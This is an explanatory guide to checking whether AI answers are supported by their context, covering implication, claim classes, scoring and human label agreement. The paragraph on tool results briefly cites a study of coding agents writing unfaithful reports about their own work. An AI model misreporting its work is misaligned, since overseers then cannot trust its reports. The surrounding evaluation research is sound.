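A claim can read well and still leave out a condition. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about his remarks on a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly reject the claim.

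They therefore judge a claim by what happens when someone adds the missing context. Their software wrote the fullest version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on the original and the fuller version, and compared the results. For about 19% of Claimify's claims, and 22% of those from three other methods, the fuller version either got a different verdict or needed different evidence. Some of these differences may be noise from the searches.

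The test is simpler when the context is fixed. The reviewer judges the short claim, then the full one, and keeps the full one if the verdicts differ. Suppose the answer had told the father that his son's membership would cost £12 a year. The context would support the short claim, "membership costs £12 a year", but its exemption for under-16s would contradict the full claim.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes software that automates this check. It uses the parts of a claim to find evidence, then scores each passage again against the whole claim to restore conditions lost in splitting. It does not detect when an answer leaves out a condition stated elsewhere in the context.

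Reviewers should not rely on software to catch altered conditions. Yin and colleagues tested six checkers on claims that changed a qualifier, a condition or the emphasis of the source, and the best one caught only about 45% of these claims.

#### Reading the sentence in place

Yin and colleagues avoid rewriting. Their checker, ContextCheck, receives the source document, the sentence to check and all the sentences before it in the answer. It may use the earlier sentences to work out what the sentence means, but never as evidence, because otherwise one invented sentence could support the next. In their example, an answer about two new phones says "Its body is made of titanium". The earlier sentences show which phone "its" refers to, but only the product specification can confirm that the body is titanium.

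The earlier sentences do help. When Yin and colleagues removed them from both training and testing, ContextCheck's macro F1 on summaries of council meetings fell from 92.2 to 88.6. Macro F1 gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight. The test may be easier than real work because it includes only sentences on which four language models all agreed.

Rewriting can also change a verdict for the wrong reason. One summary sentence stated that New York's and New Jersey's responses to the coronavirus "reflected the growing urgency of the crisis". A checker correctly rejected it. After GPT-5 replaced vague phrases such as "both states" with the states' names, the same checker accepted it, although the source still didn't support it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the first verdict was a lucky guess.

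They present another case as a success for rewriting. A summary described "this initiative" as part of a broader effort to create a vibrant community space, with new housing and amenities. The checker wrongly rejected the sentence, then accepted GPT-5's rewrite, which named the Lincoln Park Landscaping Project. But GPT-5 also added details of the project's funding and dropped the phrase about a vibrant community space, one of the points the checker had objected to. The clearer name may have helped, but the checker was judging two different claims. A reviewer should change only the words needed to identify the people, things and conditions in a claim.

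### 5. Search the whole context for evidence

Support for a claim may be spread across several parts of the context. In an example by Yu and colleagues, a user asks about the rules for a free trial, and the answer includes the claim that verified new users can receive a one-time seven-day extension. One sentence limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another requires users to be new and to verify their identity, and a third, further down, allows eligible users one extension of seven days.

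Their checker first reads the context in short overlapping chunks, here two sentences at a time. No chunk contains all three sentences the claim needs, so the claim fails in every chunk. The checker treats that result as inconclusive and reads the whole context at once. It then combines the three sentences and accepts the claim. Likewise, a reviewer should never call a claim unsupported after looking only at the passage most similar to it.

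Reading in chunks is still useful because a small contradiction is easier to miss in a long text. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, they found that most of the improvement came from checking claims against chunks. The second reading helped more on some datasets than on others.

The search continues after you find one supporting passage, because another passage may change or qualify it. According to Sutradhar and colleagues, a workplace decision may first appear in an email, change in a later discussion and end up in a planning document. An answer based on the first email would have clear support there but would be out of date. On the library page, the exemption for under-16s comes right after the fee, but in a longer document it could be pages away.

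The reviewer should record the evidence for each claim separately. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports that splitting claims into smaller ones raised a checker's F1 score by about 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every smaller claim almost eliminated the gain.

### 6. Write down the missing step

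If the evidence and the claim differ, the reviewer writes down the step that connects them. For the café, the step is subtracting one hour from 6 pm. For the son, it is that 14 is under 16. For Essex, it is that Harlow is a town in Essex, plus the assumption that the library is in the town it is named after.

The statement about the study rooms relies on "some" suggesting "not all". The cancellation test shows that this is only a suggestion, because the library could add, without contradicting itself, that it has refurbished every room. "Await" may also imply that the library plans to do the remaining work, and the page gives even less basis for that.

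The Saturday closing time can't reasonably be inferred from the page, which lists only weekday hours. If the wording suggests anything about Saturdays, it is that the hours differ.

Yin and colleagues trained one version of ContextCheck to write a similar record, in which it plans the check, quotes the relevant evidence and states each inference. In one test, a company's report listed 2016 cash flows of 262, −472 and −102 million dollars, and the claim was that cash had changed by −312 million over the year. ContextCheck added the three figures and accepted the claim. Several other checkers made a mistake that is easy to find in their written reasoning. They subtracted the balance at the end of 2016 from the balance at the end of 2017, which gives the change during 2017.

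The record can also show a hidden assumption. Adding the three figures gives the full change in the company's cash only if nothing else affected it, but cash-flow statements often have another line for exchange rates.

Written reasoning does not always lead to a better verdict. On summaries of interviews, the version of ContextCheck that explains its verdicts scored 88.0, while a version that gives only a label scored 91.4. The version with explanations did better on claims that needed arithmetic. Even when an explanation doesn't improve the verdict, it helps with diagnosis because a second reviewer can dispute a particular step.

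Yin and colleagues decide whether a step adds information by separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world, much as Ding and colleagues do. They allow "decoding", which includes working out a percentage from given numbers, but not "enrichment", such as adding the formula Fe₂O₃ to "iron(III) oxide". A chemist could object that the formula follows from the name, so specialist documents will need an agreed list of what counts as decoding.

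### 7. Assign a class

With the evidence and the missing step side by side, most classes are easy to assign.

| Claim | Evidence in the context | Missing step | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 2019 | It opened on 3 May 2019 | None | Explicitly supported |
| Membership is £12 a year | Membership costs £12 a year | None | Explicitly supported |
| The café shuts at 5 pm on weekdays | The library closes at 6 pm and the café an hour earlier | 6 − 1 = 5 | Implicitly supported |
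| A 14-year-old can join free | Under-16s pay nothing | 14 is under 16 | Implicitly supported |
| Some study rooms still await refurbishment | The library has refurbished some | "Some" suggests "not all" | Implicature only |
| The library is in Essex | Its name is Harlow library | Harlow is in Essex | Dependent on outside knowledge |
| The library closes at 6 pm on Saturdays | Weekday hours only | No valid step | Fabricated |
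| Visitors can book study rooms online | Visitors cannot book rooms online | None | Contradicting |

"Implicature only" is an addition to Ding and colleagues' six classes. It needs its own label because their scheme is unclear about how to treat such claims, and some rules accept them.

The last two claims call for different responses. The library may close at 6 pm on Saturdays, and a complete timetable could settle that. The context already shows that the answer got online booking wrong.

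### 8. Recompute the score

The claim ratio now depends on which classes count as support. The library answer produces four different scores as the rule becomes more generous:

| What counts as support | Claims accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated information only | Opening year, membership fee | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Also deductions from the context | Café's closing time, free membership at 14 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
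| Also implicatures | Rooms awaiting refurbishment | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Also outside knowledge | Location in Essex | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Each row adds its claims to those above it. Which rule to use depends on the application, but the reviewer should report the rule along with the score. Even then a score can be ambiguous, because a rule that allowed outside knowledge but not implicatures would also give 5/8, with the Essex claim accepted and the study rooms claim rejected.

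The claims about the Saturday closing time and online booking fail under all four rules. They are also the most likely to cause the family trouble, since the father may plan a Saturday around the wrong hours or look for a booking page that doesn't exist. The reviewer can have both corrected before anyone decides whether Essex should count.

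## How does confusing implied with stated content cause false alarms and missed errors?

The library answer gave two closing times that do not appear on the page: 5 pm for the café and 6 pm for the library on Saturdays. The page implies the café's closing time but gives no basis for the Saturday one. A checker that accepts only stated information will reject both, raising a false alarm when it reports the café's time as unsupported. A checker that accepts anything plausible will pass both, so the unsupported Saturday time becomes a missed error.

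Reviewers raise false alarms and miss errors because they don't check the inference that leads from the context to the claim. That inference usually takes one of about a dozen forms, and a reviewer can identify each by asking a simple question.

### Why checkers reject valid conclusions

The evidence for a claim may be in several places. *VeriTrail* (2025) describes a checker for answers that a model produces in stages, for example by summarising summaries, and includes a manual review of 120 of the checker's mistakes. In one news report, a sentence about a fall in Nike's apparel units appeared several lines below the heading "North America". The checker found the sentence but not the heading, so it rejected a claim about North America because the sentence didn't name a region. In another case, it found the stories of all three women in the novel *Weyward* but rejected the claim that they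 are interconnected, because the links are subtle and scattered through the book. A reviewer can check which part of the claim still lacks support, and whether another passage or a heading supplies it.

Joining passages also creates room for error. Two documents that mention "the director" may refer to different people. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels the individual steps in a model's reasoning, found more unfaithful steps in tasks that draw on several passages. It suggests that reasoning can fail at each link between facts. A correct conclusion doesn't prove that the links were sound, since 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

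Other claims need a calculation. A leaflet that sets a maximum dose of 2 grams a day supports "the limit is 2,000 milligrams", even though the figure 2,000 isn't in it. The reviewer should write out the calculation and check whether the context supplies every number and rule. A gram is 1,000 milligrams by definition, so the leaflet is enough. Converting the travel policy's 150 euros into dollars needs an exchange rate, which the policy doesn't give. Calculating a date can also depend on an unstated rule. If a customer signs a contract on 1 March and has 30 days to cancel, the last day is 30 March if the day of signing counts and 31 March if it doesn't. The contract supports one of these dates only if it explains how to count.

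The claim that a 14-year-old can join the library free applies a general rule to one person. A checker that searches for a sentence about 14-year-olds won't find one. It needs to determine whether the case meets every condition of the rule and falls under no exception. If the page had offered free membership only to under-16s living in Essex, the son's age would not have been enough. Experts may also hesitate over such claims. The annotation scheme in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists deduction as one reason a summary sentence can be ambiguous to evaluate, even when all the premises come from the source.

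When the context consists of tool results, the general rule may describe how a tool behaves. Suppose a test program stops at the first failure and its log shows that it started the final test. The log implies that all the earlier tests passed, although no line reports it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) evaluated a detector on reports by coding agents (models that write and run code) about their own work. The detector flagged some claims that human annotators had accepted as inferences from a tool's behaviour. Such a claim is implicitly supported if the context describes how the tool works. Otherwise it depends on outside knowledge.

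A pronoun or an alternative name can also hide support. If a report introduces Northfield Foods as "the Group" and later states that the Group closed two factories, it supports the claim that Northfield Foods closed them. The reviewer should check what each name refers to and where the context establishes it. This check also catches names that are related but not equivalent. *VeriTrail*'s checker accepted the claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, though the articles showed only that member states had. Its written reasoning even included a note that the evidence did not mention NATO itself as a supplier.

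Some checkers rely heavily on matching words. On the library page, under-16s "pay nothing", so a search for "free" finds no support. Matching words can also make a false claim look supported, since "visitors can book rooms online" shares almost every word with the sentence that rules it out. A reviewer can reword the claim in the context's own terms and check whether its meaning has changed. Checkers built on language models depend less on exact wording, but Yu and colleagues report that theirs may reject a faithful answer when the context contains repetition, conflicting information or small inconsistencies in form.

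A judge's instructions can make all these false alarms more likely. In one prompt, *Averaging Bias* (2026) has the judge accept a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it, and reject the sentence when in doubt. The café's closing time might count as trivial, but a conclusion drawn from three distant passages probably would not. The prompt makes sense for anyone who considers missed errors worse than false alarms, but a rejection under it is poor evidence that the context doesn't imply a claim.

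### An experiment with implied entailments

A checker's training can have a similar effect to strict instructions. Havaldar and colleagues built a dataset, Implied NLI (INLI), to investigate this. It pairs each premise with four hypotheses: an explicit entailment, an implied entailment, a neutral statement and a contradiction.

The researchers began with 10,000 examples from four existing collections. Two of the collections contained questions with indirect answers and explained what each answer meant. In one example, Teresa asks a colleague, Alicia, whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies, "I could do with a stiff drink", meaning yes. The other two collections contained social situations and the norms that apply to them, such as a food fight in a restaurant, which people consider taboo.

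Gemini-Pro, a Google language model, turned each example into a premise and an implied entailment. For Alicia's reply, the implied entailment was that she hopes to spend time with Teresa later. The model then changed words in the implied entailment to produce the other three hypotheses, so that all four would look alike. It also paraphrased most of the hypotheses to remove wording that might give away the label. This produced about 10,000 premises and 40,000 hypotheses. To check the quality, the six researchers labelled a sample of 200 pairs, with three researchers labelling each pair. The majority agreed with the dataset's label for 93.5% of the pairs.

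Havaldar and colleagues then estimated how many implied entailments older datasets contain. They trained T5-XXL, an older Google model, to tell implied from explicit entailments and ran it on four datasets that developers commonly use to train inference models. Two of the researchers checked 80 of its labels and agreed with 92% of them. Separately, the team trained a copy of T5-XXL on each older dataset and measured how often it recognised the entailments in INLI.

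| Training dataset | Share of its entailments that are implied | Accuracy on INLI's implied entailments | Accuracy on INLI's explicit entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3.7% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| SNLI | 9.3% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 71.4% | 98.3% |

Three of the four models therefore missed about half of the implied entailments, while recognising more than 90% of the explicit ones. The model trained on ANLI, which has the largest share of implied entailments, did best. This fits the explanation that models miss implied entailments because they were trained on few of them. But the other three datasets show no such pattern, and ANLI also differs from them in that its creators deliberately collected examples that earlier models got wrong.

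Further training provides better evidence. Havaldar and colleagues took a model trained on all four older datasets and trained it briefly on INLI, with implied and explicit entailments under one label. Its accuracy on INLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%, and its accuracy on each older dataset changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

They also gave six larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, a prompt with eight examples. These models, tested in August 2024 and long since superseded, labelled between 61% and 74% of the implied entailments correctly. Because they had to choose among all four labels, calling an implied entailment explicit counted as an error, but a checker that made the same mistake would still accept the claim.

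#### How far the results apply to document-based answers

INLI consists of conversations and social situations, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that its lessons may not carry over to medical, legal or other formal text. Even within the dataset, a model trained only on the conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on social situations.

A language model wrote the INLI test material, and people checked only a small part of it. A model that saw the hypotheses without their premises still labelled 68% of the implied entailments correctly, so some labels are too easy to guess. Havaldar and colleagues found that overall hypothesis-only results were in line with those on older datasets, but a high INLI score may still partly reflect guessing from the hypothesis rather than reasoning from the premise.

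The biggest problem for context adherence is how "implied" is defined. Alicia could add that she would rather drink alone, cancelling the suggestion that she hopes to see Teresa. In another example, Jeanette reluctantly complains to her homeowners' association after many attempts to settle a noise problem with a neighbour. The dataset labels it as implied that she thinks that bad neighbours should be held accountable, but she may only want some sleep. A model that rejects these hypotheses loses points on INLI, although a reviewer who requires strict entailment would reject them too.

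The accuracy of about 50% supports the conclusion that training mostly on explicit entailments leaves a model poor at recognising what readers infer. It does not measure how often a checker raises false alarms on answers based on documents. Training on INLI corrects this weakness, but could also teach a checker to accept what a document only suggests as if the document stated it as fact.

### Why checkers accept unsupported additions

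A missed error is often a claim that keeps the subject and most of the words of a real passage but goes beyond what the passage supports.

#### "May" becomes "does"

A check of a confident claim should start with how confident the source was. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray report that named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD. A clinician relying on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

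Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. Between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, depending on the model and task. Rewriting findings as newspaper copy produced the highest rates. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

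Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed more certainty than the source in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. An application that summarises its own summaries could therefore end up stating a possibility as a fact through a series of changes, each too small to attract attention.

The rates include slight shifts that many readers would not notice. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the judge model matched their average view better than a typical annotator did. Dropping "may" is a clearer error than changing "we find" to "researchers have found", but checkers can miss even the clear cases. Yu and colleagues report that their checker sometimes treats cautious evidence and a firm restatement as equivalent because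 both cover the same topic.

#### A sequence becomes a cause

Suppose a company report states that a new chief executive arrived in March and that sales rose in April. An answer that credits the chief executive with the rise adds a cause the report doesn't state. The reviewer should check whether the context gives a reason for the rise or only the order of events. A single verb may add the cause, as in "the new chief executive lifted sales". Even "sales rose after the new chief executive arrived", which the report supports, will suggest a cause to many readers.

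#### One case becomes a general rule

A report that 40 of the 60 patients in a trial improved does not support the claim "the drug helps people with this condition". The reviewer should check whether the claim covers more than the people or things the source examined.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the source. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity ("75% of participants" becoming "patients"), moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Dropping a quantity was the most common change. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies tended to produce more of these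 broader conclusions than simply asking for a summary.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of medical articles with expert summaries, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the Claude models did much better than the three worst. The measure depends on grammar, so "the drug reduces pain" counts as broader than "the drug reduced pain" even where a reader would take both to report the same trial. Dropped quantities and added recommendations are more serious, because they change which people the claim covers or what readers should do.

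#### "Some" becomes "not all"

The cancellation test exposes this mistake by checking whether the source could add "in fact, all" without contradicting itself. Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model they had trained on MNLI, on sentence pairs with "some" and "all". Its verdicts followed the implied meaning 55% of the time and strict logic 36%. A checker that behaved this way would often accept "not all managers can approve higher rates" as supported by a policy stating only that some can.

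BERT also treated several pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", as synonyms, so it could accept a claim that results were excellent when the report only called them good. The percentages don't describe current checkers, because the test sentences came from templates and the model is long out of date. A reviewer can still look for both mistakes.

#### Silence becomes denial

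The library page doesn't mention parking. An answer that says the library has no car park treats this omission as evidence, and the reviewer should ask which sentence rules a car park out. The instructions for *VeriTrail*'s human annotators stress that if the articles don't mention something, the evidence is insufficient and the claim is not refuted. Models can make the same mistake with structured data. In RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, models sometimes read an empty database field as "no".

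An omission counts as evidence when the context states that it is complete. If a timetable states that it lists every train and lists none after 9 pm, it implies that none run after 9 pm.

#### The latest event mentioned becomes the latest that happened

The latest product recall listed in a safety report from March happened in January. If a user asks in September about the company's most recent recall, the report supports only "the latest recall in this report was in January", because the company may have recalled something in June. The reviewer should check the date up to which the context is complete, which may be earlier than its publication date.

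*VeriTrail*'s annotators could use publication dates to resolve a conflict between documents, for example if a 2020 article named China as the most populous country and a 2021 article named India. The dates show which article is newer, but not whether anything has changed since it was published.

#### The user's premise becomes a fact

The father might have asked, "Why did the library raise its fee this year?" An answer that the library raised it to £12 to pay for the refurbishment would fit the page well, since both the £12 fee and the refurbishment are mentioned there. But the rise appears only in the question. The reviewer can notice that evidence is missing by setting the question aside and checking what still supports the claim.

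The father's question is good evidence of his son's age, but it can't confirm that the library's fees rose, because he is not an authority on its past fees.

*MultiHoax* (2025), a collection of questions with false premises, notes that models often answer such questions without noticing the falsehood, and that a false premise is harder to detect when recognising it means connecting several facts. A checker that reads the question along with the documents could also miss the false premise. In tests by Jeretič and colleagues, BERT concluded from questions like "Did Jo's cat go?" that Jo has a cat. It drew the expected conclusion at least 80% of the time, counting only cases where it had passed related control tests. BERT correctly identified what the speaker takes for granted, but the question is not evidence that Jo has a cat.

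#### A plausible detail fills a gap

Checkers also miss errors when they rely on what is usually true instead of on the source text. In one novel, a woman called Charlie is eager to reunite with Harry, and *VeriTrail*'s checker accepted the claim that Harry is her husband on the grounds that her anticipation implied it. The checker also accepted that Nvidia works with other "tech giants", because the articles mentioned partnerships with Alphabet and Oracle. The articles did not describe either company as a tech giant, so the checker probably relied on background knowledge.

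*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a RAGTruth answer about sesame seeds. One passage mentioned that people can make their own sesame milk. The answer added instructions to grind the seeds and mix them with water, and cited a passage about toasting. The human annotator acknowledged that the method might be correct but marked it as new information. In all these cases, the reviewer should ask which words in the context supply the detail.

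### What a second look at RAGTruth found

People miss such errors too. Yu and colleagues found many more unsupported passages in RAGTruth than its original annotators had marked. They used a language model to check the original labels of 2,675 answers. The model's results differed from the labels for 1,546 answers, or about 58%. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these answers and discussed their disagreements. The team kept the original labels for the remaining answers after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correctly labelled.

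The review added 3,540 unsupported passages. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 answers. The table gives the types of error Yu and colleagues identified among the new passages.

| Type of error | New passages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another. The answer calls it a "common route" for people joining an organisation there |
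| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | An illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | Conditional legal reasoning becomes a settled conclusion |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

The legal example combines several errors. The source discussed whether people connected with the University of Virginia and the fraternity Phi Kappa Psi could sue *Rolling Stone* magazine for defamation. It said the fraternity would need to prove damages, but the answer stated that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". The answer also claimed that the fraternity's ability to sue was limited because it was not a public figure, which reverses the source's reasoning. A checker that looked only for the right topic,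 names and legal terms would miss these errors, because the answer contains all of those terms.

Generalisations, inferences stated as fact and interference from prior knowledge make up about 64% of the new passages. In each, the answer goes beyond the source, but someone reading quickly could mistake it for a fair interpretation. A reader can settle most of the numerical errors, however, by repeating the calculation.

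These shares cover only the errors that the original annotators overlooked. Obvious inventions are probably under-represented, because those annotators were more likely to catch them. The method may also have missed some errors, because nobody rechecked the cases where both the model and the original annotators overlooked a mistake, except in the sample of 70. The two reviewers knew that a model had flagged every label they saw, which may have made them more inclined to find errors. They also used the new labels to evaluate their own checker.

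Annotators for an earlier project, RAGTruth++, rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers and raised the number of marked passages tenfold, from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues report about three times as many passages across the larger set. Both results indicate that the original labels missed many errors, though the true number depends partly on how strictly the annotators read. A checker trained on the original labels would have learned to accept many of the passages added later, and a careful checker tested against those labels would appear to raise false alarms when it was right.

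### How reducing one kind of mistake can increase the other

Developers can make a checker more willing to accept implied information, but it may then also accept more unsupported additions. *VeriTrail* reports a test that replaced the checker's detailed instructions with a short question asking whether the statement was true or false based on the context. On claims about news articles, the share of supported claims the checker accepted rose from 81% to 94%, but the share of unsupported claims it caught fell from 90% to 43%.

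Searching for longer had mixed results. The checker normally works backwards from the final answer through the earlier stages of writing to the source. One version stopped the first time it found a claim unsupported, while another continued until it had reached that verdict three times in a row. On claims about novels, the longer search raised the share of supported claims the checker accepted from 77% to 95%, while the share of unsupported claims it caught fell only from 84% to 81%. On news claims, the share of supported claims it accepted rose from 82% to 97%, but the share of unsupported claims it caught fell from 89% to 50%.

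The tests included only a few dozen unsupported claims of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference between novels and news is still plausible. Evidence in a novel may be hundreds of pages apart, and a longer search can bring it together. The news articles were self-contained, so there was less genuine support to find, and searching further gave the checker more chances to accept a weak inference. A developer who adjusts a checker after complaints about false alarms should therefore also test it on claims known to be unsupported, because users are unlikely to notice and report the errors it misses.

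## How far do people agree on what a context supports?

Developers usually measure a checker's false alarms and missed errors by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Those labels contain errors too, as the second look at RAGTruth showed. Some are slips that careful rereading corrects. In other cases, two careful readers still disagree, often because nobody told them whether common knowledge or loose wording should count as support.

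### How much of a summary is open to dispute

To count how many sentences fell into each of their classes, Ding and colleagues took documents and summaries from FaithBench, discarded its labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-8B. This gave them 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labeled the sentences after passing a quiz on difficult cases. A second annotator reviewed each label, and the researchers then used five language models to check all the labels except "dependent on outside knowledge" and "ambiguous". If any model's answer differed from the label, the annotators looked at the sentence again.

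| Class | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicting | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

A reviewer who accepts only stated information would pass 61% of these sentences. One who also accepts deductions would pass 74%, and one who accepts outside knowledge as well would pass 83%. The verdict therefore depends on the reviewer's rule for 22% of the sentences. A smaller share, about 15%, fail under every rule because they are fabricated or contradict the context.

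The rule also affects a model's measured error rate. About 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were fabricated or contradicted the source, and another 16% were ambiguous or relied on outside knowledge. A strict reviewer who counted both groups as errors could report an error rate of about 22%.

These shares come from two people in the same field who reviewed each other's work, so they don't measure how often two strangers would agree. The annotation software also highlighted passages likely to be relevant, which saves time but may draw attention away from evidence elsewhere. Despite the many checks, another reader corrected dozens of mistaken labels.

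Ding and colleagues also compared some of their labels with FaithBench's originals. In one case, an article mentioned the 46th Booker Prize without giving the year, and a summary dated it to 2014. All the original annotators accepted the summary's sentence, either because they knew the date or because they didn't notice that it was missing from the article.

Disagreement can be just as misleading. The four original annotators split over the claim that Camilo Villegas tied a record with his two holes-in-one. One called it benign and two called it questionable. The article contradicts the claim, because the record was for the whole day's total. This was a reading error, and the claim would be unsupported under any rule.

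In a third, harder case, Turkey said that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to "Syrian airspace". The original annotators all rejected the sentence. Ding and colleagues relabelled it ambiguous because "its" could have more than one meaning. Most readers would take "its" to mean Turkey's, so another team could reasonably change the label back.

### Agreement about an answer and about its words

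*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported agreement on a much larger scale. Its 17,790 answers came from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. Two of them independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third review followed if their markings differed considerably.

The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers. About 43% of the answers ended up with at least one marked passage, and two people who each flagged 43% of answers at random would agree about half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a high score of roughly 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

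Agreement on the marked passages was lower, at 78.8%. This figure is more relevant to diagnosing a low score, which requires knowing which words are unsupported. Two annotators can both reject an answer but object to different parts of it, so a correction based on one annotator's markings might not resolve the other's objection.

One published example shows how fine these decisions can be. A passage about ultrasounds advised having a 3D scan between 20 and 32 weeks "to get good pictures", and added that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which was annotated as an evident conflict. The answer is wrong only because it changed "good" to "best", and a quick reader could easily miss the error.

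High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since two people who overlook the same passage will also agree. Yu and colleagues found many overlooked passages when they rechecked RAGTruth. Their own two reviewers discussed their differences, and fewer than 0.5% of the reviewed cases remained in dispute. This suggests that the reviewers were consistent, but two researchers who discuss every difference tend to develop a shared standard.

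*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured accuracy as well as agreement. Its annotators chose one of four labels for each sentence. After two rounds of training, individuals were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, agreeing pairs would have been right at least 92% of the time. The gap is small, but it is consistent with some sentences misleading many readers in the same way.

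### Additions that may be true, and empty fields

Niu and colleagues knew that applications would use different rules, so they added two further labels to disputed passages. One, "implicit_true", is for information that is absent from the context but may be true, such as a local police officer's name or a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. "Implicit" here means background knowledge, and the annotators still counted these details as hallucinations.

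In answers to questions, 846 of the 2,927 marked passages (about 29%) had this label. The share was below 10% in the other two tasks, summarising news and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. It may be higher for answers because the questions concerned daily life, where a model has plenty of general knowledge to add, while a news summary gives it fewer opportunities to do so.

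The label used for the 29% covers information that "may be truthful", so the figure doesn't measure how many additions were correct. Ding and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring a reliable web page for each missing fact. A developer who accepts outside knowledge would still need to check the 846 passages before removing them from the error count.

The other label, "due_to_null", concerns empty fields in structured data. If the outdoor seating field in a restaurant's record is empty, a model might write that the restaurant has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues counted this as an error because the records normally used "False" or "No" for a negative, so an empty field meant the answer was unknown. Passages with this label made up 17.7% of those marked in the business descriptions.

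That decision greatly affects how the models compare. The annotators marked 354 passages in GPT-4's business descriptions and 384 in GPT-3.5's, so the models look about equally unreliable. But 209 of GPT-4's passages came from empty fields, against 69 of GPT-3.5's. In a database where an empty field means "no", GPT-4 would have 145 errors and GPT-3.5 315. People could agree about every description and still disagree about which model did better if they didn't know what the database's owner meant by an empty field.

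### How many labels are wrong or debatable

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels across 14 test collections. They assembled 1,749 examples, each with a document and a statement that earlier annotators had labelled as supported or unsupported. The two labels were about equally common. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In about 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the label. Judge models then assessed whether the dissenting explanations were complete, coherent and sound, which left 344 examples for people to review.

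Two of the researchers spent about four minutes reviewing each example. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong, which they did for 117 examples, or 6.7% of the full set. In 68 examples, both found that the model had made a mistake. They classed the other 159 examples, 9.1% of the set, as ambiguous.

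Human reviewers therefore clearly supported the original label in only a fifth of the cases that reached them. They also found the work hard. Their first-round agreement was 52.4%, and they rechecked 171 examples to separate mistakes from real disagreements.

They sorted the ambiguous examples by the main cause.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What makes the verdict uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or only hints at something. It may give part of a person's name while the statement gives the full name |
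| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has several reasonable meanings, or is too vague to pin down |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact that is not in the document, such as that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on rounding, as when the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The categories overlap. One example depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" both referred to Manchester United. Seo and colleagues placed it under knowledge but noticed it was also contextual, because the rest of the article helps show which club "United" means.

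A reviewer can remove some of this ambiguity by setting clear rules in advance, such as whether to accept rounding or whether a chemical formula counts as outside knowledge. Ambiguity from incomplete documents and vague sentences is harder to resolve, because the reviewer has to guess what the writer meant.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original collections. They had already used a language model to remove about 42% of the candidate examples as unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. Removing them would have lowered the share of ambiguous examples. They also did not inspect about 1,400 examples, some of which may have had wrong labels that happened to match the answers of all four models.

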